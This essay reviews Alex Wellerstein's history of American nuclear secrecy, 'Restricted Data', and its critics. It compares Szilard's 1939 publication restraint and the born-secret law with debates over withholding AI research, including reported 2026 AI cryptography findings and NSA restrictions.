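# Alex Wellerstein's "Restricted Data" and the debate over openness in AI

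## What the book says about nuclear secrecy

*Restricted Data* (University of Chicago Press, 2021) is a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science at the Stevens Institute of Technology. It covers American attempts to control knowledge about nuclear weapons from the late 1930s, when physicists first asked one another not to publish, into the early twenty-first century. The title is the legal term for a category that Congress created in 1946 for information about nuclear weapons, nuclear energy and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb).

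Wellerstein had already written his Harvard dissertation on the subject, completed in 2010, according to his curriculum vitae (Wellerstein, 2026). Outside his field, people know him mostly for NUKEMAP, a website that simulates the effects of a nuclear explosion. He has no security clearance and told D'Agostino (2021), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he would not want one because he sees no value in knowing things he cannot share. He worked from declassified files and Freedom of Information Act requests, and he found that most of what officials black out is boring. The government once sent him two copies of the same classification guide that two officials had blacked out differently, and by comparing them he could sometimes read the full text.

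### Fission, and some terms

Scientists knew early in the twentieth century that uranium holds a great deal of energy, but they had no way to release it on demand. In his newsletter *Doomsday Machines*, Wellerstein (2026) quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy, who said in 1909 that a bottle containing about a pound of uranium oxide held as much energy as some nine hundred tons of coal. Soddy called that energy practically valueless because uranium takes a billion years to release it.

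In fission, the nucleus of a uranium atom absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction steady, while a bomb lets it multiply until the energy comes out in about a millionth of a second. News of fission spread early in 1939, months before war began in Europe. From then on, an ordinary measurement, such as how many neutrons a split nucleus releases, was also a clue to whether a weapon could work.

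Wellerstein describes the resulting puzzle in his introduction. A general can keep a battle plan secret indefinitely because it exists only in the minds and papers of his own side, but any competent laboratory can discover a fact of physics.

Writers on AI face a related difficulty and have their own terms for it. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Publication norms are a research field's shared expectations about what to publish, when, and in how much detail. Much of the argument concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, treats a finished model as a large file that a rival could steal.

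### The secrecy regime

Wellerstein thinks "secrecy" by itself is too vague to write a history of, so he writes about a secrecy regime, "a bundle of thoughts, activities, and organizations" through which some people come to know a thing and others do not. He explained the regime's parts most plainly two years after publication, in his reply to a discussion of the book on the history forum H-Diplo (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). The parts are rhetoric, practices and institutions.

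Rhetoric covers the goals, fears and justifications that make people want secrecy, and these changed a good deal. In 1939 the physicists who proposed silence hoped to keep scientists in Nazi Germany from thinking about chain reactions. During the war the managers of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, also hid it from Congress so that members could not shut it down, and from Japan to preserve surprise. Later reasons for secrecy included the arms race with the Soviet Union and fears of nuclear terrorism and of new nuclear states. Each new purpose also changed what counted as the secret.

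Practices are the things people do to keep information secret, and many of them are mundane. In 1942 a Cornell physicist, C. P. Baker, wrote "secret" by hand on every page of a long report and added on the last page that they needed a stamp. Stamps soon followed, along with clearances, code names, guards, oaths and false rumors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied above all on compartmentalization, which means giving people only the information their own task requires. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps one employee in a hundred knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. Groves relaxed this rule after J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him that the work would stall unless the leading scientists could talk across specialties. Another practice was to keep information off paper, as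 when David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the president the number of assembled bombs from memory in 1947.

The Commission, the civilian agency that took over the program that year, is an institution in Wellerstein's sense. Institutions standardize and enforce the practices, and continue them after the people who invented them have left. He attributes the regime's momentum to institutions. Germany's defeat removed the original reason for secrecy, but the fences and clearances stayed and could serve later reasons. Declassification, an official decision that information is no longer secret, became a routine of the same system, and the government classified the report in which a committee first drew up proposals for it.

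The fear, the practice and the organization can change separately. In 1939 the physicists had a fear and a practice, self-censorship, but no organization that could compel anyone to follow it. By the 1950s the organization could outlast almost any change in what people feared.

### Three periods

Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, clearly summarizes the book's chronology. During the Second World War, the scientists' voluntary silence gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project. In the Cold War, officials tried to separate dangerous knowledge about weapons from safe knowledge about research and civilian power, which they were eager to spread. The boundary kept shifting. In one of the book's examples, a gas centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

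From the 1960s on, outsiders challenged nuclear secrecy. Some were companies that hoped to profit from centrifuges and laser fusion. After Vietnam and Watergate, activists whom Wellerstein calls "anti-secrecy" rejected the premise of official secrecy and set out to break it, while reformers only wanted to repair it. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopedias, and in 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing it.

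The book's chapters on the years up to 1950 take up about 220 pages, and those on the seven decades since take up about 165, according to Wellerstein's *Table of contents for Restricted Data* (2021). In his reply to the reviewers, he defends this deliberate imbalance by arguing that people make the real choices about a new kind of institution in its early years, and that those choices determine which options remain later. He also admits that the emphasis suited the available sources, since he had far more internal documents for the early period.

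Wellerstein told D'Agostino that only about seven people set the guidelines for the entire classification system and about three drafted the Restricted Data clause. Chance also played a part. Drawing on the book, Wilson suggests that the category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked news in early 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, just as a congressional committee was writing the law. Wellerstein finds this history somewhat encouraging, because people may later rethink rules that a handful of fallible people improvised.

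### Whether secrecy worked

Wellerstein does not answer the large question. "I still don't know, and I am not sure I ever will," he writes on page 405. Two pages later he concludes that "the value of 'secrets' appears overblown". Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, historians of state secrecy, quote both lines in the roundtable and find the admission of ignorance curious in someone who knows the subject so well.

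The two statements are compatible because they concern different questions. To judge whether the secrecy regime worked, one would have to compare the actual world with one in which the United States had kept fewer secrets, and nobody can observe that world. The value of a written secret is a narrower question, and there are actual cases to examine. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that when countries tried to get the bomb, their success or failure rarely depended on information that someone could write down. Expense, politics, treaties, allies and sabotage explain more. A bomb program needs enormous plants and tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can hardly put on paper.

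Even a secret of low value may have some value, however. The best argument for secrecy, as Wellerstein reconstructs it, is that if missing information adds any time or cost to another country's program, diplomats have more opportunity to act. He does not think this argument is crazy, and although he thinks evidence for it is hard to find, it could still be true.

Wellerstein has at times been blunter. Shapin quotes him as saying that if all the secrecy went tomorrow, "the world would not measurably become more dangerous". That is difficult to reconcile with page 405 unless one treats "measurably" as a major qualification. The low estimate also applies to a particular kind of technology, one that takes a large industrial effort to build even with the information in hand. In the interview with D'Agostino, he names a computer virus as a counterexample, because the written code is already the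 finished product.

Wellerstein is much less hesitant about the harms of secrecy. An official deciding whether to release one small technical fact sees a modest benefit, perhaps a little help to solid-state physics, and a worst case in which a hostile state gets closer to a bomb. Waiting a few years looks sensible, and Wellerstein grants that the reasoning is not bad. But thousands of such decisions produce an oversized stock of mostly trivial secrets and a public that believes it cannot discuss nuclear policy. He thinks this silence contributed to the size of the American arsenal. Even scholars told him that too much was secret for them to judge the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, though a good deal is public.

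### Critics and replies

Lebovic and Mistry admire the research but complain that the book has no "big, splashy argument". Wellerstein replies with a large claim, which he calls implicit, that people practiced secrecy for reasons that changed and that the weapons did not dictate its form. A good deal of writing on the bomb assumes the opposite.

Their more serious objection concerns the 1940s, when some scientists and officials hoped to put atomic energy under international control, which would have removed much of the reason for national secrecy. Wellerstein assumes that no workable system was possible and discusses the idea mainly through the physicist Niels Bohr, whom he considers a poor advocate. Lebovic and Mistry question this treatment. They argue that the alternative deserved fuller consideration because the attempt to keep the bomb secret helped to sour relations with Moscow and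 create the hostile world that secrecy presupposed.

Wellerstein does not answer this, but Eglė Rindzevičiūtė does in her introduction to the roundtable. She writes that Stalin was very unlikely to accept such controls, that the designers of the first Soviet bomb were loyal to the regime and distrusted the West, and that Soviet scientists began to call for abolition only in the 1960s. Her evidence makes the book's assumption more plausible, but the book is still too brief on this point, since its readers have to take the impossibility of control largely on trust.

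Jonathan Hunt, of the US Naval War College, thinks Wellerstein is too hard on Lilienthal, who came to the Atomic Energy Commission wanting more openness and achieved little of it. Lilienthal had to answer to a suspicious congressional committee, and then the Soviets tested their first bomb and Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a spy. His successor, Gordon Dean, comes off better in the book largely because he never professed ideals that he could fail to meet. Wellerstein replies that his sympathies lie with Lilienthal, which is why the failure interests him, and that "it is hard to do the expansive and risky things."

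Hazel O'Leary, the secretary of energy, was a more successful reformer. Between 1993 and 1997 she released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the stocks of bomb material. Steven Aftergood, who watched her reforms at close range, objects in a review for the Federation of American Scientists that Wellerstein's account of them is cursory. He concludes that who runs an agency matters more than how its rules are worded. But he concedes that O'Leary's successors behaved much like her predecessors, as one would expect from Wellerstein's view of institutions.

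Wellerstein himself raises the charge that he is too kind to the censors, and he grants "some truth" in it. He says most writing on secrecy describes it from the outside, and he wanted to show it from the inside. There he often found people who shared their critics' doubts but risked their jobs or prison if they broke the rules. He also noticed that anti-secrecy activists usually accepted the need for some secrets but trusted only themselves to decide which ones.

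This approach leaves the harm done by secrecy in the background. The law professor Sudha Setty gives an example from outside the nuclear field. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the government withhold the accident report on a military plane crash from the widows of three civilians who had died in it. When the government declassified the report in the 1990s, it contained no military secrets, only evidence of the negligence the widows had alleged. An accurate account of conscientious officials can still miss such harm. Wellerstein accepts the general point when Michael Falcone makes it, and says his book is more about how secrecy worked than what it did to people.

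### From the bomb to AI

Falcone, a historian at the Harvard Kennedy School, is also the reviewer who applies the argument to AI. He starts from the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that a society that accepts nuclear power plants must also accept a technical, industrial and military elite to run them, and asks whether the same is true of AI and biotechnology.

Falcone's evidence comes from biology. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, scientists worried about genetic engineering agreed on narrow voluntary guidelines, while governments largely stayed out. A huge industry followed, and Falcone wonders whether that result was too open. Decades later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twin girls, and Beijing considered rules so broad that they could have hampered harmless research, which Falcone suspects was too closed. He fears that AI will repeat the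 pattern of nuclear secrecy, in which officials impose control, critics revolt, and a permanent technocracy forms between them. As a remedy, he proposes political engagement across the whole of society. The warning is Falcone's, not Wellerstein's, and it rests on analogy because he offers no case from AI itself.

Wellerstein has said little about AI in print, but he has spoken to audiences interested in it. He lists a 2017 talk on secrecy and the control of science at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI among other threats to humanity, and a 2023 lecture on controlling sensitive technology to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. In the abstract of a 2019 lecture, *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, he proposed to draw lessons for technologies that may pose "novel existential risks", but did not name any.

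In the last paragraph of his reply to the reviewers, Wellerstein names AI, virology and cyberwarfare among the fields to which arguments about scientific secrecy have moved. He writes that these fields can take no simple answers from nuclear history, apart from the truism that choices made now will narrow the options that seem available later, because systems of secrecy "are easier to create than to un-create". Publication is even harder to undo. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that he sees some truth in a remark by Lewis Strauss, a later chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission whom he otherwise detests, that a secret once released is released forever.

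## Researchers who withheld their findings: fission in 1939 and AI code-breaking in 2026

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England in 1933, led the first attempt to keep nuclear research secret. Soon after he arrived in England, he began to wonder whether some element, when struck by one neutron, might give off two, so that the reaction would sustain itself. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

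The historian Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists had little enthusiasm for this. They thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and disliked secrecy on principle. Wellerstein defends the skeptics in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Katja Grace conducted in April 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He told her that the patent presupposed a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that Szilard planned to look for it first in iridium, about fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table.

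### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He needed to know how many neutrons each fission releases, because a chain reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus. Releasing more than one does not guarantee growth, since some neutrons escape from the uranium and some nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, the figure physicists accept today, more than two in five must split another nucleus. If every fission led to two more, about eighty doublings would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

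Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When Szilard proposed secrecy, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

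On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, but said only that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority. The journal delayed printing. When the French note appeared, Fermi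 concluded there was no secret left. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released, was still unpublished.

His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban with a specific plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would wait to print them. The manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists, P. M. S. Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could make a bomb and that anyone could keep the work from military experts, but he agreed to ask his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. A group in Washington also promised to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort.

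Joliot refused, for several reasons that Weart draws from the French physicists' recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. He and his colleagues expected industrial power long before any bomb, and they needed to publish first to get money for it. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. And they doubted that papers passing privately through four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

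Joliot's group then published its measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission. That figure was too high by one, which made a chain reaction look easier than it is, because at 3.5 only two neutrons in seven need to cause another fission to keep the reaction going. The Columbia group also published.

Szilard's plan needed everyone's agreement, so one refusal was enough to defeat it. Even with Joliot's cooperation, it could not have hidden the general idea, because a news release of 24 February had already announced the possibility of an explosive chain reaction. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. Secrecy could still have protected only the measurements a government would need to decide whether to pay for one.

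### From self-censorship to military secrecy

The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940, more than a year after Szilard's first appeals. The physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on fission before deciding whether to print them. An author no longer had to judge alone whether a result was dangerous, or wonder whether a competitor would publish it first.

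Wellerstein told Grace that secrecy developed in four stages. Individuals first censored themselves, and then the journals took over in what he calls community censorship. Next came "civilian secrecy", when government research organizations under the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the fission work outside military command. One of them, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, compartmentalized its projects, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), and these years also brought publication restrictions and secrecy orders on patents. Military secrecy began when the Army took charge of the bomb program. The transition was gradual, running from 1939 to 1943.

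The people who set up the early stages of secrecy thought it would be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Wellerstein considers Szilard's campaign a failure on its own terms, but he thinks it mattered because it got physicists thinking concretely about weapons and security, and because its system for reviewing papers became part of the wartime secrecy regime. He rates it above Szilard's more famous contribution, the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, which he thinks hardly changed when the bomb was ready.

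### Did the silence mislead Germany?

In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that carbon could serve as the moderator in a reactor that runs on natural uranium. They did not publish the result, and withholding it is reputed to have changed the war. Such a reactor needs a moderator to slow neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily, and a good moderator must also absorb very few of them.

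German physicists measured carbon themselves, got a discouraging result, and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist (2002) calls the carbon report probably the most important paper that physicists voluntarily withheld. Quist, not Wellerstein, suggests that the German program might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American results.

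It assumes that the Germans made a mistake which the American paper would have corrected. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the German physicists, encouraged that idea after the war. He blamed Walther Bothe, who had measured graphite in January 1941, for leaving air between the blocks. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) note that the historian Mark Walker has discredited uncritical acceptance of Heisenberg's claims. They went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the experiment.

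Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through the graphite, a distance *L*, and calculated the absorption from σ<sub>a</sub> = 1/(3*N*²σ<sub>s</sub>*L*²), where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and σ<sub>s</sub> expresses how readily carbon scatters neutrons. A shorter distance means more absorption. Bothe measured a distance of 36 centimeters, which gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, while Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for pure carbon. (The barn is a very small unit of area used to express the likelihood of a nuclear reaction.) Bothe and the Americans both used a scattering value that was too low, which inflated their absorption figures by about a fifth.

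After correction, Bothe's graphite has a neutron absorption cross section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any that Fermi's group considered. Air does not explain the result, because gaps of even one percent would have raised the figure to nearly 18. Furnaces could not remove boron, so manufacturers had to start with an unusually pure raw material. The Americans had a suitable petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The German manufacturer, Siemens, had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and later had to use coke made from coal.

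Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right about the graphite available to him and that choosing heavy water was rational. He was wrong about carbon itself, and the American paper would have helped him there. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron just months later without American help. Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of Quist's claim. Publication might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite sooner, and in 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of a purer grade in 1940. But a graphite reactor needs hundreds of tons, and Germany's main obstacle was a shortage of material rather than Fermi's secrecy.

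Secrecy also did little to stop physicists in different countries from discovering a more basic idea, that a reactor would work if someone found a suitable moderator. According to Weart's list of unpublished discoveries, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all had the idea between June 1939 and February 1940.

### AI researchers take up the case

MIRI was interested in Szilard as part of a wider search for people who had foreseen a danger years ahead and tried to prevent it. Wellerstein's answers to Grace were not especially encouraging. He described Szilard as half crank and half visionary, and thought neither the patent nor the Einstein letter had achieved much. After the interview, Grace wrote a case study of Szilard for the institute.

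Some later writers on AI use a simpler version of this history. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, present the physicists as a precedent for restricting AI research and reproduce Quist's passage on graphite in a footnote without questioning it. They also write that the scientific community feared a Nazi atomic weapon in the decades before the war, but Szilard was nearly alone in worrying about chain reactions until 1939. They do acknowledge that the science behind the bomb was already public and that building one took infrastructure.

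In February 2019 OpenAI made the first well-known attempt by an AI company to hold back a language model. It announced GPT-2, a program that generated fairly coherent text, but kept the largest version private for fear that people would use it for disinformation and spam. OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. Two recent graduates published a model the same size as the largest version in August, and OpenAI released the full model in November. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, uses the term "staged release" for the practice of releasing increasingly powerful versions over time.

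Wasil and colleagues wanted AI companies to go further. They proposed review boards of safety and security staff, and a questionnaire about catastrophic risks for researchers to complete before publishing a paper or sharing a model. Researchers would also deposit sensitive findings in private repositories that recorded the date. This last proposal closely resembles the plan Weisskopf cabled to Paris, and it addresses the same worry that scientists who withhold a finding may lose credit for it to someone who publishes.

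Openness was already declining. By 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing so freely, and Anthropic said that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. Commercial rivalry also discouraged publication, but formal rules were rare. The small company Conjecture published a policy on information hazards in 2022, and Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, found no other company with one. He criticized Conjecture's policy for defining levels of secrecy without explaining which technologies belonged in each, leaving that choice to an appointed coordinator.

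### The encryption findings of 2026

In the summer of 2026 AI companies began telling the US government about results that they did not intend to publish in full. According to VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The bodies they told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the United States.

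The NSA asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic has held off on such research since October, that Google nearly stopped its own in November, and that OpenAI had also paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Axios was less sure that all three companies had complied. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times had reported a few days earlier that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it.

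On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations responsible for national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes.

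The companies did not mention a pause in the statement, and they defended the kind of research they had reportedly paused. They argued that cryptographers come to trust a code when it survives repeated attempts to break it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

The NSA has drafted rules that would go beyond the pause. Reuters's sources said the agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and limits on how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in codes. It also wanted to see any significant findings first. When Constantin (2026) reviewed the reporting on 7 December in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, it was unclear whether the rules would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

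Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the government was right to claim such decisions for itself, but the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." According to one source, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Some foreign cryptographers could also find their own work classified and lose access to it. Large companies and independent experts argued that controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

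Soghoian's objection is persuasive against the idea of a lasting monopoly. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, much as teams in Paris and at Columbia both found the neutrons, and the flaws are in mathematics that anyone can study. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China would steal the American work, and keeping the methods secret makes theft harder. Even a few months' delay could be useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027. The value of delay supports withholding a method of attack, but it is a much weaker reason to stop looking for flaws that a rival may find anyway.

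The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it got the proposed first look, it could keep a useful flaw to itself. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the agency secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that the government withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. He also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an official encryption device that would have let the government hold the keys. An outside computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a serious vulnerability in it. This time, however, the NSA warned the public, and did so sooner than the companies had expected.

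### How closely 2026 follows 1939

In both cases, researchers raised the alarm and voluntarily withheld findings before there were any rules. A small research team working closely with the NSA would resemble Wellerstein's civilian secrecy, except that the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Clearances would be closer to the Army's system. The physicists took about four years to go from voluntary restraint to the Army's system, while the AI companies went from private warnings to draft rules in about half a year.

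They also largely skipped the stage of community censorship. Breit's committee consisted of physicists who judged other physicists' papers, whereas in 2026 a few companies and an intelligence agency settled matters in private, without most cryptographers. Cryptography has a closer precedent. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) describes how an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned an engineering society in 1977 that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Four years later a study group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily give the agency a first look at their papers before publication, though without clearances.

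The NSA also asked for more restraint than Szilard did. It asked companies to stop the research, whereas Szilard wanted the research to go faster and the results to reach every friendly laboratory, and asked only that they not be published. No one has reported an attempt to bring Chinese laboratories into the pause, which would be the equivalent of the cable to Joliot.

Perhaps the most important difference is that encryption can be replaced, whereas no one could change how uranium behaves. Once a system has moved to the new codes, a flaw in the old ones is mostly useful for reading messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. The government could therefore tie any restrictions to the progress of that move and end them when it is complete. The physicists of 1940 also expected their secrecy to be temporary, but they could not set an end point in this way.

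## The "born secret" law and proposals to classify AI research

In 1946 Congress made much of the wartime secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing fissionable material or generating power from it. The definition does not depend on who holds the information or where it came from. A fact that fits it is secret from the moment someone discovers it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and stays secret until officials release it. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified".

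In ordinary classification, an official judges that some of the government's own information could harm national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Restricted Data needs no such decision. James Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, a column for lawyers, explained that the government had to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act describes, not that anyone had classified, leaked or taken the information. For the state of mind, reason to believe that the information would give a foreign country an advantage is enough.

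### A law written during a spy scare

Senator Brien McMahon's original bill of December 1945 was liberal about research, and scientists broadly supported it. Its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information". After news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada, McMahon called Groves and the director of the FBI to a closed session, where Groves revealed that a British physicist had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. The section's title became "Control of Information". In the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Lebovic and Mistry praise Wellerstein's account of the drafting, in which the sweeping rules come from "a mess of political imperatives" rather than a considered theory of what a secret is.

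James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers who had worked on the bill, harshly criticized the resulting law. In a 1948 passage that Mark and Scher reproduce, they compared its information section to the customs of a tribe that owns an image of the god of war and is terrified that someone will copy it.

Congress revised the Act in 1954, mainly so that companies could develop nuclear power. The new version allowed scientists to share nuclear research with industry and directed the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the exchange of technical information. It also relaxed the test for declassification from whether a release would adversely affect the common defense to whether it posed an "undue risk". However, Congress slightly broadened the definition of Restricted Data, which already covered the manufacture and use of weapons, to include their design.

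The government has seldom applied the Act to people outside its own programs. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* not to print an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine changed the text and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. Steven Aftergood wrote in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) that the government had last classified privately generated information in 2001. That year the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, ruled that parts of SILEX, an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers, were Restricted Data.

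### The *Progressive* case

The only court test of the doctrine began with *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that commissioned Howard Morland in 1978 to write about secrecy in weapons production. Morland persuaded a congressman to send the Department of Energy some questions about plutonium, and the department classified the questions. Morland never held a security clearance, but he reconstructed the general arrangement of the hydrogen bomb from published articles and interviews with weapons scientists, and drew it. According to Wilson, one of his sources was an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key to the bomb with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951.

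In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials could not demand cuts without confirming that Morland was right, but if they kept quiet, the article would appear. Hunt adds that they did not realize the editors hoped for censorship, which would draw attention to their cause. The department offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the rest could run. The magazine replied that it would publish everything unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

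The government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public, but argued that public facts can become dangerous, and therefore secret, when someone puts them together. Falcone calls this the mosaic theory and cites the legal scholar David Pozen's objection that nobody can falsify such a claim.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that no one could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since the work takes a large industry and a group of gifted scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. One of his examples was a French fission team in the late 1930s that failed to account fully for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction, an oversight no other physicist noticed for about a year. Warren was also reluctant to believe that the information was easy to find, because only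 five countries had the hydrogen bomb more than a quarter of a century after the first American test.

The judge based his decision on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would injure the freedom of the press, but that error could be reversed, whereas wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On 26 March, after offering the two sides a last chance at mediation, he issued what he believed was the first injunction of its kind against a publication in American history.

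Warren's comparison is lopsided because it weighs a definite harm to the press against the full harm of a nuclear war, although by his own account the article could only have made such a war slightly more likely. That reasoning could justify censoring almost any fact about a sufficiently terrible weapon. Arguments for restricting AI research because AI might cause human extinction can make the same mistake if they leave out how much a particular paper would change that risk.

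The ruling also did some of the damage that the government had feared, because any foreign weapons program could read it. Warren found that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons, and that Morland's account was more accurate and detailed than anything in print.

Meanwhile, other people tried to find the secret themselves. In September the *Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter about the design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, and the government dropped the case as moot. Shortly before that, a Justice Department lawyer had admitted that nobody could know "what was out there", according to a passage of Wellerstein's book that Lebovic and Mistry quote. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its cover story in November.

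The born-secret provision is still law, and no appeals court has upheld it or struck it down. Hunt writes that the *Progressive* case led to a circuit court opinion that invalidated the concept of Restricted Data, but the entry for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, consists only of the word "DISMISSED". Justia's *1979 Western District of Wisconsin US Federal District Court Case Law* lists two trial court rulings, from March and June. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but other judges are free to ignore it.

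### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying AI research. They ask which laws would survive a lawsuit, and do not say that classification should take priority over other policies. Under the scheme they examine, federal agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research wherever it took place, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

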